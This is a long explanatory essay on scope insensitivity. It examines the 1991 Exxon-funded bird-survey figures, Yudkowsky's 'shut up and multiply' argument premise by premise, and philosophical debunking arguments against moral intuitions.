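# Scope insensitivity and expected-value calculation: should arithmetic overrule moral intuition?

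## What scope insensitivity is and what it means to multiply

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency of feelings, judgments or payments to change little when the number affected changes a lot. In the best-known example, researchers at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina asked shoppers in Georgia in 1991 what their households would pay to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the measure would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

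Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have concluded from these figures that decisions about many lives should rest on explicit calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the figures in his essay *Scope Insensitivity* and urges would-be altruists to reason about the numbers, and not only act on their pity for one oil-soaked bird. Whether this conclusion follows depends first on what the survey measured.

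### The bird survey

Exxon paid for the research after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The company expected the federal and state governments to claim damages for harm to nature, including losses to people who would never visit the coast. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes this "nonuse" value as the value people place on certain goods simply because they exist. Economists estimate it by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people their willingness to pay, meaning the most they say they would give for a public good. Exxon's experiments tested whether the method was accurate, and a poor result would have helped the company's case.

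Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Recruiters stopped adults in two Atlanta-area malls, excluding full-time students, and 1,205 of them filled in a bird questionnaire, about 400 for each of the three versions. The researchers picked Atlanta partly because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the birds' migration corridor, so few shoppers would have hunted or watched them. Respondents read that a proposed federal rule would make owners cover their waste-oil ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass the cost on in higher prices. After a reminder about their income and expenses, they wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. The versions differed only in the number of deaths and the share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds this represented, described as "much less than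 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent".

The averages of $80, $78 and $88 come from the 855 answers that remained after the researchers cleaned the data. The median offer was $25 in every group. Two statistical tests on the full distribution of answers found no significant difference between any pair of groups. A regression that controlled for age, hunting and attitudes gave averages of $59, $59 and $71, again with no significant difference. A second form of the regression gave $81, $80 and $123, and the offer for the largest number of birds was significantly higher, though only at the weak 10 percent level.

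In a companion experiment in the same monograph, shoppers offered $144 on average for centres that would limit the damage from small oil spills, but $95 for a programme that included the same centres and added protection against large spills.

Exxon's funding is a reason for caution. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in the 2010 reissue that the company put no pressure on the choice of studies. William Desvousges recalled there that the team's proposals responded to a list of research ideas Exxon had circulated. He also says he expected the method to pass such a simple test and was surprised when it failed. The design is hard to fault for its purpose. Mall shoppers do not represent the country, but the researchers only wanted to compare the groups, and they handed out the versions at random. The comparison does not show why the offers were so similar across versions, and a household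 could have had sensible reasons to ignore the number.

### A formula for the response

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, a psychology paper that happens to share its title with Yudkowsky's essay, describe responses to numbers of victims with one formula:

R = X × N^b

Here R is the response (such as money or volunteers' hours), X is the response to a single victim, N is the number of victims, and the exponent b sets how fast the response grows with N. When b is 1, the formula reduces to R = X × N, so each additional victim adds as much to the response as the first. This is linear valuation, which means valuing N equal lives at N times the value of one. When b is 0, the number of victims has no effect on the response.

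Two answers are enough to find b. Dividing one by the other cancels X:

88 / 80 = (200,000 / 2,000)^b, so 1.1 = 100^b, and b = log 1.1 / log 100 ≈ 0.02.

With that exponent, multiplying the number of birds by ten raises the offer by about 5 percent. A household that offered $80 for 2,000 birds and valued birds linearly would have offered $8,000 for 200,000. The same curve implies an offer of about $68 to save a single bird, though the researchers never asked anyone that question.

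The exponent's second decimal place is not very reliable. Offers varied so much within each group that, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the data are compatible with any exponent from slightly below zero to about 0.1. The regression averages imply 0.04 in one form and 0.09 in the other, and all of these values are far below 1.

The same calculation works for other surveys that Yudkowsky cites. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28 percent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one, which gives b of about 0.06. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, increasing the stated risk of death about 600-fold raised offers from $3.78 to $15.23, which gives b of about 0.22. The word "insensitivity" covers both this partial response and the answers about birds, which barely changed with the number.

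Dickert and colleagues draw four curves with this formula. The table shows the values on each curve if the response to one victim were $10. The exponents 1.2, 0.5 and −0.5 and the threshold of 100 are only illustrative.

| Curve | Exponent | 1 victim | 10 victims | 100 victims | 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Steeper past a threshold | 1 up to 100 victims, then 1.2 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | about $39,800 |
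| Flattening | 0.5 | $10 | $32 | $100 | $316 |
| Falling | −0.5 | $10 | $3.16 | $1 | $0.32 |

The straight line expresses the egalitarian principle that all lives have equal value. Using it to guide spending also assumes that each additional person costs the same to save. The steeper curve adds a concern for the survival of a group. Once deaths pass a threshold T, beyond which the population can no longer sustain itself, each further death matters more than the one before. (The formula as written jumps at T, so it is better read as a line that bends upward there.) Dickert and colleagues call both curves normative, meaning that they express how people ought to value lives, and allow that other normative curves are possible.

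The paper offers the remaining two curves as descriptions of what people do. On the flattening curve, each additional life counts for less than the last, much as the eye and ear respond less to each further increase in light and sound. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing. On the falling curve, concern is greatest for a few victims and shrinks as the toll rises. The paper's example is the weak public reaction to the genocide in Darfur. The amounts people offered to save birds fit a flattening curve that is nearly horizontal. The oil-spill averages fell, but two averages are weak evidence for a falling curve.

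The claim that the straight line is the right one is a moral claim, and it needs its own argument because the offers themselves don't establish it.

### Multiplying lives and multiplying chances

People who recommend multiplication usually mean both multiplying the value of a life by the number of lives, as linear valuation requires, and multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. An action's expected value is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value.

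Suppose a rescue team can save 10 people for certain, or can try a plan with a 10 percent chance of saving 200 people and a 90 percent chance of saving nobody. If each life saved counts as 1, the certain rescue has an expected value of 10. The risky plan has an expected value of 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0 = 20, so a team that maximises expected value chooses the risky plan.

Expected utility keeps the probabilities but replaces the count of lives with a utility, a number for how much each outcome matters. Utility need not rise in proportion to the count. Let the utility of saving N people be the square root of N, which is the flattening curve with b = 0.5. The certain rescue scores √10, or about 3.16, and the risky plan scores 0.1 × √200, or about 1.41, so the team should take the certain rescue. With these numbers, the risky plan scores higher once b exceeds about 0.77. If utility is proportional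 to the number of lives, the two methods always agree.

Someone can therefore weigh every outcome by its probability and still reject linear valuation, or hold that 200 lives are worth exactly 20 times as much as 10 and still refuse to give up 10 certain rescues for a small chance of saving many more. The bird survey's question attached no odds to the rescue, so the answers show only how people respond to the number of lives, not how they treat small chances.

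People often contrast calculation with moral intuition, in which a case or principle seems right or wrong before any argument is given for it. For example, letting a child drown to keep one's shoes dry seems wrong. Psychologists use "intuition" for a kind of mental process, and Dickert and colleagues define intuitive processing as mainly automatic and affective, in contrast to controlled reasoning. A moral intuition need not involve strong feeling, however. Many people find it obvious, before hearing any argument, that a stranger's life is worth as much as a neighbour's. This intuition is one of the main supports for multiplying, so a person who defends the arithmetic is relying on some intuitions while rejecting others.

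### Judging one option or several

Each shopper in Georgia saw one number of birds and never learned that other versions existed. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call this separate evaluation, as opposed to joint evaluation, in which a person judges several options side by side. Most real decisions fall somewhere between the two. For example, a buyer who views houses one at a time still remembers the earlier ones.

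People can rank two options differently depending on whether they see them separately or together. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 69 students how much they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it underfilled, and the other heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered an average of $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7. Without a comparison, it is hard to judge how much 8 ounces is, but easy to see that a cup is not full.

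Hsee and colleagues make the same point about test scores. An assessor who knows only that higher is better will react to a score of 610 much as another such assessor reacts to 590, but someone who sees both scores will notice the difference. A figure like 2,000 birds is also hard to judge alone, so people who each see one figure might offer similar amounts even if they would care a good deal about the difference when shown both. In the foreword to the reissue of Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle concedes something close to this, that respondents who see one level of injury face a harder test than buyers in a market, who see the alternatives.

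Some evidence suggests that the display also affects whether people add at all. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, by Weaver and Garcia, reports four studies in which people tended to average the items in a bundle, such as a résumé, when they judged it alone and to add them when they compared two bundles.

### Feelings, offers and verdicts

The kind of answer people give is separate from how the options are presented. People's feelings, the amount of money they offer, and their judgment of which option is better can each stay the same as the number at stake increases.

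A newspaper reader may feel about as sad at a report of 2,000 deaths as at a report of 200,000. We can ask whether that sadness is adequate, but the reader has not claimed that the two disasters are equally bad. The amount people give depends on their income and their beliefs about who ought to pay, as well as their concern for the victims, and Dickert and colleagues themselves warn against inferring the value of lives directly from donations. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, or over $1,000 a person. That year's flood in Pakistan affected about 20 million people and drew $2.2 billion, or $110 a person. But aid may have been easier to deliver in Pakistan, or each dollar may have bought more there.

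A verdict is a claim, such as that saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000, or that it is no better. It can be true or false, and it can contradict another verdict. The researchers in the malls did not ask for verdicts. The averages of $80, $78 and $88 came from different groups of people, so no respondent contradicted himself.

The dispute over calculation is mostly about moral verdicts, while the best-known evidence of scope insensitivity is mostly about feelings and offers to pay. The main question is what the insensitivity of feelings and offers to numbers shows about verdicts. Suppose someone judges that sparing any number of people a mild headache matters less than saving one life. If that judgment comes from picturing a single sufferer and having a feeling that does not grow with the crowd, the bird survey is a reason to doubt it. The survey has much less force if the judgment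 comes from a considered view about what one person may be made to give up for the small comforts of others. The bird data cannot distinguish these cases because they record only what people said they would pay.

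## The argument for "shut up and multiply", premise by premise

Yudkowsky's slogan for preferring the arithmetic to the feeling is "shut up and multiply". He made the case for it in *One Life Against the World* (2007), in *Feeling Moral* (2008), which he first published as *Circular Altruism*, and in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008). Nate Soares, who writes in the same tradition, gives a more personal version in *On caring* (2014). Neither writer numbers his premises, but together the essays contain an argument in five steps:

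1. Feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of people affected.
2. The worth of a life does not depend on how many other people someone saves.
3. So a response that ignores the number is an error.
4. Calculation corrects the error.
5. Where feeling and calculation conflict, follow the calculation.

Step 1 is a claim about psychology, and both writers support it partly from their own experience. Soares writes that a star as big as a million Earths and one as big as a billion both seem vaguely large to him, and almost equally so. He calls his sense of concern a "care-o-meter" and thinks it is calibrated for about 150 people. Yudkowsky recalls turning a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment, and says the elation matched that of a major scientific insight.

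Yudkowsky also cites an experiment that he calls the worst case of scope insensitivity he has heard of. People could contribute to a treatment for eight sick children, or for one child from the group. The treatment cost the same either way, but people gave far more for the single child. The description fits Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005). This result now looks less secure. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. People were no more willing to give to an identified single victim than to an unidentified one. Step 1 can still rest on the flat offers for birds, which do not depend on this result.

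### Why a life should count the same however many there are

The argument depends most on step 2, since without it a flat response might be the right one. Yudkowsky argues for this step with the example of a donor who has $100. She could spend $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece, saving 25,000 people in total, or spend all $100 on one effort that saves 50,000. If she agrees that saving 50,000 is better, she has to judge her separate gifts by their total.

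This argument doesn't establish that value is linear in lives saved, because it requires only that more lives are better than fewer. Suppose value grows only with the square root of the number of lives. The single gift then scores about 224, and the five smaller gifts, which save 25,000 lives in total, score 158, so the donor should still make the single gift. But with a flattening curve, the ranking can change if she scores each gift separately. The five gifts then score about 71 each, or 354 in total, which is more than 224, so she would choose the plan that saves half as many people.

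Yudkowsky's other argument is about totals. Anyone who concludes from the experiment with the sick children that helping one child is worth more than helping eight has to explain how the seven extra children lower the total value. He asks how it can be better to have 1,329,342,410 happy children than 1,329,342,409, but worse to have seven more than that. He says the decision to save a child here cannot depend on how many children are alive on the other side of the planet.

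If each further life saved adds the same value v, however many have already been saved, then the value of saving N lives is V(N) = N × v. A flattening curve breaks this condition. On the square-root curve the first life adds 1 and the hundredth adds about 0.05, so pulling a child out of a river would matter a twentieth as much on a day when other rescuers had already saved ninety-nine people. That is very hard to believe, except where the value of saving one person depends on whether others are saved, as it does if the people in danger are the last of their kind.

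Still, the argument applies to a donor who gives less for eight children than for one only if she takes her offer as a judgment that helping the eight is worth less. Step 3 is therefore easier to defend as a claim about judgments than as a claim about feelings or gifts.

In *One Life Against the World*, Yudkowsky considers three reasons someone might deny that saving the world is much better than saving one person: perhaps both rescuers fulfil a duty to save what lives they can, perhaps the person who saves six billion people is not six billion times as virtuous, or perhaps one life is already so precious that more lives change little. He replies with a story about two deaf children asleep on a railway line. A man drags one clear but leaves the other in the path of a train, because he thinks he has already done a deed of unimaginable worth. Nobody would accept this excuse. But the story does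 not show that the value of the two lives adds up, since someone could also condemn the man for failing a separate duty to rescue the second child.

Yudkowsky concludes from linear valuation that people have a duty to maximise the number of lives saved, and that anyone who knowingly saves one life when they could have saved two is as damned as a murderer. This does not follow, because a person can think that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one without blaming a rescuer who saves only one.

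### Gambles and coherence

Multiplying by probabilities needs its own defence, and Yudkowsky's relies mainly on coherence. In *Feeling Moral* he compares saving 400 people for certain with a 90 percent chance of saving 500 and a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. He says most people take the 400, although the gamble has an expected value of 450, but most take the gamble when the choice is described as 100 certain deaths or a 10 percent chance of 500 deaths. The options are the same in both versions, so anyone who switches is responding to the wording.

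The switch does not show which answer is right. For that, Yudkowsky adds in brackets that lives saved "don't diminish in marginal utility", which is linear valuation again. A weaker assumption would have been enough, because the square-root curve also favours the gamble, though only by 20.1 to 20. The certain rescue wins only when the exponent b falls below about 0.47. A person who always takes the 400, however the options are worded, may have a flatter curve than that. She would be consistent, and Yudkowsky would need step 2 to show that she is wrong.

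He also appeals to mathematical results about people who break the rules of expected utility. In a money pump, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, pays a little for each exchange, and ends up with what she started with but less money. In a Dutch book, someone accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If these results succeed, a person must maximise the expected value of some utility function. But they don't determine which function, so a coherent person need not value lives linearly.

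Yudkowsky seems to overreach when he writes that enough hiccups must add up to rival a person being torn apart by sharks, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence". (His better-known version compares dust specks in a vast number of eyes with the torture of one person.) The total must reach that level if every hiccup adds the same amount of badness. But if each adds less than the one before, the total can level off below the shark attack without any circular preference.

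### Against ranking one value absolutely above another

Many people say that no amount of money is worth a human life. Philosophers call such an absolute ranking lexical, after the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same. Yudkowsky points out that people who say this will still drive an extra mile to save $10, buy the cheapest health insurance, or sneeze without calling a doctor, although the call might have a minute chance of saving a life.

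His main objection is that the lower value would never affect a decision. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with an illustration from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which the First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction. If that law had strict priority over the other two, robots would never act on the others, because some tiny difference in the risk to a human would settle every choice. Even thinking about a lower value would waste time that could go to the higher one. Yudkowsky concludes that any value worth thinking about must be worth trading against the rest.

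He thinks people speak in absolutes because an unconditional rule signals commitment and is harder to abuse. In his view, anyone who names a price seems to be preparing to break the rule. He tells of a government agency that rejected a cost-effective life-saving project because the researchers had put a dollar value on life, but he gives no source for the story.

The argument is convincing against an absolute ranking of outcomes, but weaker against someone who treats a prohibition as a limit on her own conduct. A person who refuses ever to torture anyone has not committed herself to minimising the chance of torture everywhere. Her refusal rarely constrains her daily decisions, so she can still act on her other values.

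### Intuition on both sides

Paul Gowder objected that Yudkowsky's utilitarianism also depends on intuitions, which Yudkowsky had not argued for. Yudkowsky largely agrees that it depends on intuitions. He uses the word more broadly than "moral intuition", to mean the building block of all moral thinking, from snap judgments to long verbal arguments. He counts even modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", as an intuition that still looks good after people have formalised it and examined its consequences. He thinks someone who deleted all their intuitions would have no more morality than a rock, and that someone who kept their reactions to particular cases but refused to build general principles would end up with circular preferences.

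Yudkowsky puts more trust in the intuitions behind calculation, such as the thought that more lives are better than fewer, because they concern goals rather than the means of reaching them. Research on framing has made him distrust first impressions about means. The distinction works well for gambles and budgets, where everyone wants to save as many people as possible. It doesn't settle a dispute with someone who would rather live in a world with millions of mild headaches than in one where a person died to prevent them, because the disagreement is about goals.

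Gowder had not said what he meant by "utilitarianism", so Yudkowsky lists seven theses that might go by the name and answers each.

| Thesis | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right | Unsure about the wording |
| 2. Praiseworthy actions depend on justified expectations of good consequences | True, he supposes, but people should not worry about earning praise |
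| 3. A 50 percent chance of something bad should weigh exactly half as much as the certainty of it | Accepts |
| 4. Virtuous actions always maximise expected utility under some utility function | Rejects |
| 5. Two harmful events are worse than one | Accepts |
| 6. The same harm to two separate people is exactly twice as bad as to one | Accepts |
| 7. If A is much worse than B, some tiny chance of A is still preferable to the certainty of B | Accepts |

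He does not explain in that essay why he rejects thesis 4, though elsewhere he sets limits on what people may do based on a calculation. He also accepts that the value of a single event may be very complicated. For example, he values music partly for the joy someone took in composing it. He wants simplicity only when multiplying by quantities and probabilities.

### Multiply or divide

Soares follows one person through steps 4 and 5. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a student called Daniel meets a fundraiser for oiled birds. He decides that saving one bird is worth three minutes of his time, or $3. Then he multiplies and finds that saving the oiled birds is worth at least two months' hard work, or $50,000, to him. At $3 each, that implies nearly 17,000 birds.

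Daniel does not pay. When he thinks about hunger, disease and war in the same way, he finds that addressing them is worth far more to him than all the money he has, and he can no longer justify spending even the $3 while more urgent problems remain. The $50,000 therefore measures importance, which is useful for ranking causes, rather than his willingness to pay, which his income limits.

Consistency can also lead a person to care less about individuals. In *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022), Wei Dai, a writer on the same forums, returned to his 2010 argument *Shut Up and Divide?* Yudkowsky had started with strong concern for individuals and multiplied it by the size of humanity. Dai noticed that his concern for humanity was limited, divided it by the number of people, and concluded that it made little sense to care much about a stranger he happened to hear of. In the Georgia survey,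 a household could value birds linearly either by multiplying its $3 for one bird to get $600,000 for 200,000 birds, or by dividing its $88 offer for 200,000 birds to get about four hundredths of a cent per bird.

Readers gave Dai several reasons to prefer multiplying. One argued that feelings about individuals deserve more trust because they evolved in groups of a few hundred people at most. Dai replied that the same groups raided their neighbours, and other readers added that the argument would justify enlarging contempt for outsiders as readily as kindness to members. Another reader said he often doesn't want to help strangers but wishes he did, and has no matching wish to care less. This reply is better, though it works only for people who also wish they wanted to help. Dai claims only that the two corrections look symmetrical and that this should leave people uncertain. He does not recommend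 dividing.

Dividing changes how much a person should sacrifice for strangers, but not how rescues rank against each other. Whether a bird is worth $3 or a fraction of a cent, 200,000 birds are worth a hundred times as much as 2,000. Calculation is thus a better guide to choosing between rescues than to deciding how much to sacrifice for them.

Step 5 does not require anyone to feel differently, either. *A million is made out of a million ones* discusses a blogger who was so moved by one bereaved boy in Gaza that, in his heart, he would have traded every life in the region to bring back the boy's brother. The blogger added that this was not his considered judgment, because a great many other people had suffered equal tragedies.

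### Four claims under one slogan

People who say "shut up and multiply" may mean any of four claims, each more demanding than the last:

1. Count equal lives equally. Saving 200,000 people is worth a hundred times as much as saving 2,000.
2. Add up unequal harms. Enough small harms to many people outweigh a terrible harm to one.
3. Multiply by tiny probabilities in full. One chance in a billion of saving a billion people is worth as much as saving one person for certain.
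4. Trust the estimates. When a calculation from someone's best guesses offends intuition, act on the calculation.

The bird survey is directly relevant only to counting equal lives equally. The shoppers did not compare a great harm with many small ones, or a sure rescue with a remote chance, and they did not have to judge whether an estimate was reliable. Even on counting lives, Yudkowsky's support for linear valuation comes from step 2, not from the amounts the shoppers offered.

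The premise that equal lives count equally needs defending, since some philosophers argue that numbers don't count. The philosopher Richard Chappell points out that few people who give to charity, join campaigns or choose ethical careers seriously try to do the most good they can. Some critics dismiss effective altruism as trivial because everybody already wants to do good, and he compares them to people who insist that everyone is selfish because everyone does what they want. Chappell thinks that ordinary motives still do plenty of good, but responding in proportion to the number of lives at stake would change how most people give.

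Theses 3, 6 and 7 in Yudkowsky's list together imply that unequal harms can be added up. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of losing a leg is preferable to a certain headache, as thesis 7 allows. By thesis 3, that chance is a millionth as bad as losing the leg, so a headache is more than a millionth as bad as losing the leg. By thesis 6, a million headaches in a million different people are then worse than one lost leg. The premise about the gamble is plausible, since people run small risks for small comforts all the time. But in those cases the person who runs the risk also gets the comfort. Thesis 6 extends the result to separate people, which is the step opponents of aggregation will object to.

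The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a further argument for tiny probabilities in *On expected utility, part 2*. Suppose you would rather save five people if a coin lands heads, and nobody if it lands tails, than save one person for certain. If you faced this choice only when ten other coins all landed heads, your preference should presumably stay the same, but you would now be choosing a 1 in 2,048 chance of saving five people over a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving one. Adding more coins can make the chances as small as you like. Multiplying often gives a remote chance almost no weight. In Yudkowsky's example, paying $1,000 for a 0.0000000001 percent chance of saving a life comes to a quadrillion dollars per life. The difficult cases are those in which the stakes grow as fast as the chance shrinks.

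These essays give the least support to the premise that we can trust the estimates, because Yudkowsky mostly stipulates his numbers. *Shut Up and Multiply* (2021), a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where his essays appear, recommends overruling an intuition only when you can tell that it, and not the calculation, has probably gone wrong. It advises anyone who is unsure to do the sum and then go with their gut until they have more experience.

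The larger the gap between two options, the less accurate the estimates behind the comparison need to be. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky compares spending $700,000 on one bone marrow transplant with spending it on mosquito nets that would prevent the malaria deaths of some 200 children. If that estimate were ten times too high, the nets would still save 20 children. The choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90 percent chance of saving 500 has much less room for error, because the gamble has the higher expected value only if the true chance is above 80 percent.

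## Does the psychology show that the intuition is wrong?

Surveys can show that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the numbers involved, which is step 1 of the argument for multiplying. Step 3 makes a moral claim, that a response that ignores the number is an error. Some philosophers and psychologists try to get from the survey findings to the moral claim with a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because of the process that produced it. For example, if a friend is sure that a horse will win because he dreamt it, his confidence is no reason to bet on it.

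Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give a general form for such arguments, which in simplified terms runs:

1. Empirical premise: a judgment results mainly from some factor F.
2. Relevance premise: F is morally irrelevant, so it does not indicate whether the judgment is true.
3. Conclusion: the judgment is unjustified.

Someone who accepts a debunking argument against one of her beliefs has a reason to suspend judgment until she finds better grounds, but no reason yet to believe the opposite, since the belief may still be true. Kumar and May also require that the factor the argument identifies be a main cause of the judgment, not just a slight influence, and that the premise about that factor's relevance be more plausible than the judgment under attack.

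### Filling in the schema for numbers

The disputed judgment is that saving 200,000 lives is no better, or hardly better, than saving 2,000. One possible cause is the vividness of a single imagined victim. A person pictures one oil-soaked bird and answers from the feeling it evokes, which is the same whatever number the question mentions.

Another candidate is the share of a group that a rescue saves. Psychologists use the term proportion dominance for a preference for saving a larger share of a group over saving more people. Imagine an official who would rather fund a programme that saves 90 of the 100 patients in one hospital than one that saves 200 of the 2,000 patients in another. Saving 90 percent sounds far better than saving 10 percent, but the official's choice saves 110 fewer people.

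The relevance premise seems right for both factors. How easily a stranger can picture a victim makes no difference to what the victim stands to lose, and a patient's life is not worth less because many others in the same hospital will die.

The empirical premise is shakier. The Georgia survey recorded what people offered, not what they pictured, and the experiment with the sick children is less secure than it once looked. The share saved is a poor explanation of the Georgia offers too, since it rose a hundredfold along with the number of birds while the offers stayed flat. (The questionnaire's vague wording may have hidden most of the rise.)

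A debunker doesn't need to know the cause, however. If people's answers stay the same while the number changes a hundredfold, the number isn't guiding them. On this argument, a judgment about how much is at stake is unjustified if it fails to respond to something that matters. The survey provides most of the evidence that people's judgments don't respond to the number, at least if their offers count as judgments. The argument then depends mainly on the moral claim that the number matters.

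### The wider case against intuition

Several writers have used arguments of this kind against a much wider range of intuitions than scope insensitivity. The best-known arguments rely on two cases that Berker (2009) describes in detail in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. In one, the driver of a runaway trolley can turn it away from five workmen onto a track where it will kill one, and most people approve of doing so. In the other, a person on a footbridge can stop the trolley and save five people only by pushing a large stranger to his death on the track, and most people disapprove.

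The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such cases. They concluded that fast emotional processes lead people to refuse to push, while slower, more deliberate processes lead them to approve of turning the trolley. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of our history people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we developed an immediate emotional response to such violence. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing has been available for a million years or for two hundred. He and Greene both think that once we discard the intuitions these emotions produce, we are left with utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being.

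Greene's later argument, in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), depends less on the details of trolley cases. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for. For unfamiliar problems, where none of these has prepared us adequately, Greene argues that it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our instincts to be reliable, so we should switch to manual mode. Sending money to save thousands of strangers on another continent looks like an unfamiliar problem. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the notion of unfamiliarity. The notion does need care, since people have a good deal of experience with some modern problems and very little with others.

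In *Living High and Letting Die*, the philosopher Peter Unger (1996) compares two cases of need. In the first, which he takes from Singer, a lecturer walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond because a rescue would muddy his clothes. Almost everyone finds this abominable. In the second, which Unger calls the Envelope, you receive an appeal from UNICEF, correctly believe that $100 would save more than thirty children, and throw the appeal away. (Unger estimated the cost at $3 per child by multiplying the 15-cent price of a packet of rehydration salts by twenty, and he warned that this might still be too low.) Almost everyone thinks throwing the appeal away is not wrong at all, and people behave accordingly. In 1993 UNICEF's American committee sent such appeals to more than 4 million people it considered likelier than average to give, and fewer than one in a hundred donated in response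 to each mailing.

Unger thinks most of his colleagues are Preservationists, who treat almost every intuition about a case as good evidence and try to build principles that fit them all. His own view, Liberationism, is that many intuitions come from dispositions that have nothing to do with our basic values, and that part of a philosopher's job is to find out which ones do. He would discard the lenient reaction to the Envelope. He says people who have just learned how cheaply they could save a child often feel for a while that not giving is seriously wrong, but become lenient as they get used to the idea.

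Thirty children die in the case that people excuse and one dies in the case that they condemn, so a concern for numbers does not explain the difference in their reactions. This counts against the claim that our reactions track how much is at stake. But the pair does not isolate the effect of the number, because the cases also differ in distance, urgency, how the person learns of the need, and how many others could help.

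The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in "Moral Heuristics" (2005) that people use heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead, in moral judgment as well as in judgments of fact. Judging how much something matters by how sad one victim makes us would be a good example.

### Where the relevance premise comes from

In the standard reply to Singer and Greene, Berker argues that the quick versions of their argument fail. Emotion may be a way of noticing what matters, so showing that an intuition is emotional does not show that it is unreliable. Evolution presumably shaped our utilitarian intuitions as well as the others, along with our capacity for mathematics. We can tell that a shortcut misleads only if we already know some of the right answers, and in ethics those are what people disagree about. Sunstein himself makes a similar point. Some shortcuts also never mislead,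 such as adding up a number's digits to check whether it is divisible by three.

Berker thinks one argument is better than these. It follows the schema, claiming that the refusal to push responds to how "personal" the harm is and that this feature is morally irrelevant. But a brain scan cannot show that the feature is irrelevant. Singer and Greene both admit that they reach that judgment by moral reflection, which means by another intuition. Berker concludes that the argument rests entirely on this intuition and that the neuroscience adds nothing to it.

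He also doubts that anyone has correctly identified what people are responding to. In a 2009 study, Greene and his colleagues reported that people object to killing someone on purpose with their own muscular force. In the same data, participants who would not assume that pushing the stranger was certain to save the five were much more likely to condemn the push. Some of the objection may therefore have come from doubt that the plan would work, and that doubt is clearly relevant.

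Berker is right that the moral claim does not come from the experiment, and this is also true when the claim is about numbers. We did not need a survey of shoppers in Georgia to know that 200,000 bird deaths are worse than 2,000. But his objection that the science adds nothing to the argument is about brain imaging, and a survey that varies only the number of birds shows us something we could not have worked out by reflection. A shopper who saw one version of the questionnaire could not have known that she would have offered the same amount for a hundredth of the birds. Kumar and May make the general point that introspection is a poor guide to what influences our judgments, and that experiments are good at finding out which differences between cases change people's answers.

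### Broad and narrow debunking

Kumar and May think debunking arguments work only against small sets of moral beliefs. They argue that anyone who tries to debunk a large class of moral beliefs faces a dilemma. If the debunker points to a process that clearly distorts judgment, that process turns out to have little influence. For example, the wording and order of questions are irrelevant to morality, but a 2016 review found that about 80 percent of people's intuitions stay the same when researchers vary them, even though the review left out studies that found no effect. If the debunker points to a process that influences many moral beliefs, such as emotion or evolution, there is no good reason to think that it always distorts them.

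The claim that feelings are a bad guide to morality faces the same dilemma. Emotion shapes many moral judgments, but the pity that fails to grow with the number of victims also moves a passer-by to rescue one drowning child. People who rely on pity can misjudge how much worse a larger disaster is and still judge correctly that a death is bad.

Kumar and May defend a narrower argument, about pairs of similar cases. If someone judges two cases differently, and the main reason is a difference that does not matter morally, then at least one of the two judgments is unjustified. They illustrate it with a study of parole hearings, in which judges granted parole to about 65 percent of applicants after a meal and to almost none just before one. Hunger should not affect parole. Commentators often infer that hungry judges are too harsh, but the figures are equally compatible with judges who are too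 lenient after lunch. (Kumar and May add that one study would be too little evidence for a real debunking argument.)

In *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, Peter Königs (2020) finds the same symmetry in the case against the footbridge intuition. He points out that if people condemn killing by pushing and accept killing by a switch only because pushing involves physical contact, then the presence of contact triggers the condemnation and its absence triggers the acceptance. The finding therefore gives no reason to keep the utilitarian judgment rather than the other one.

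Something other than consistency has to break the tie. In Singer's pond argument, if distance is the only difference between the drowning child and a starving child abroad, we could be consistent by helping both or neither, but nobody would seriously propose leaving the child in the pond. Königs therefore thinks this may be a debunking argument that succeeds.

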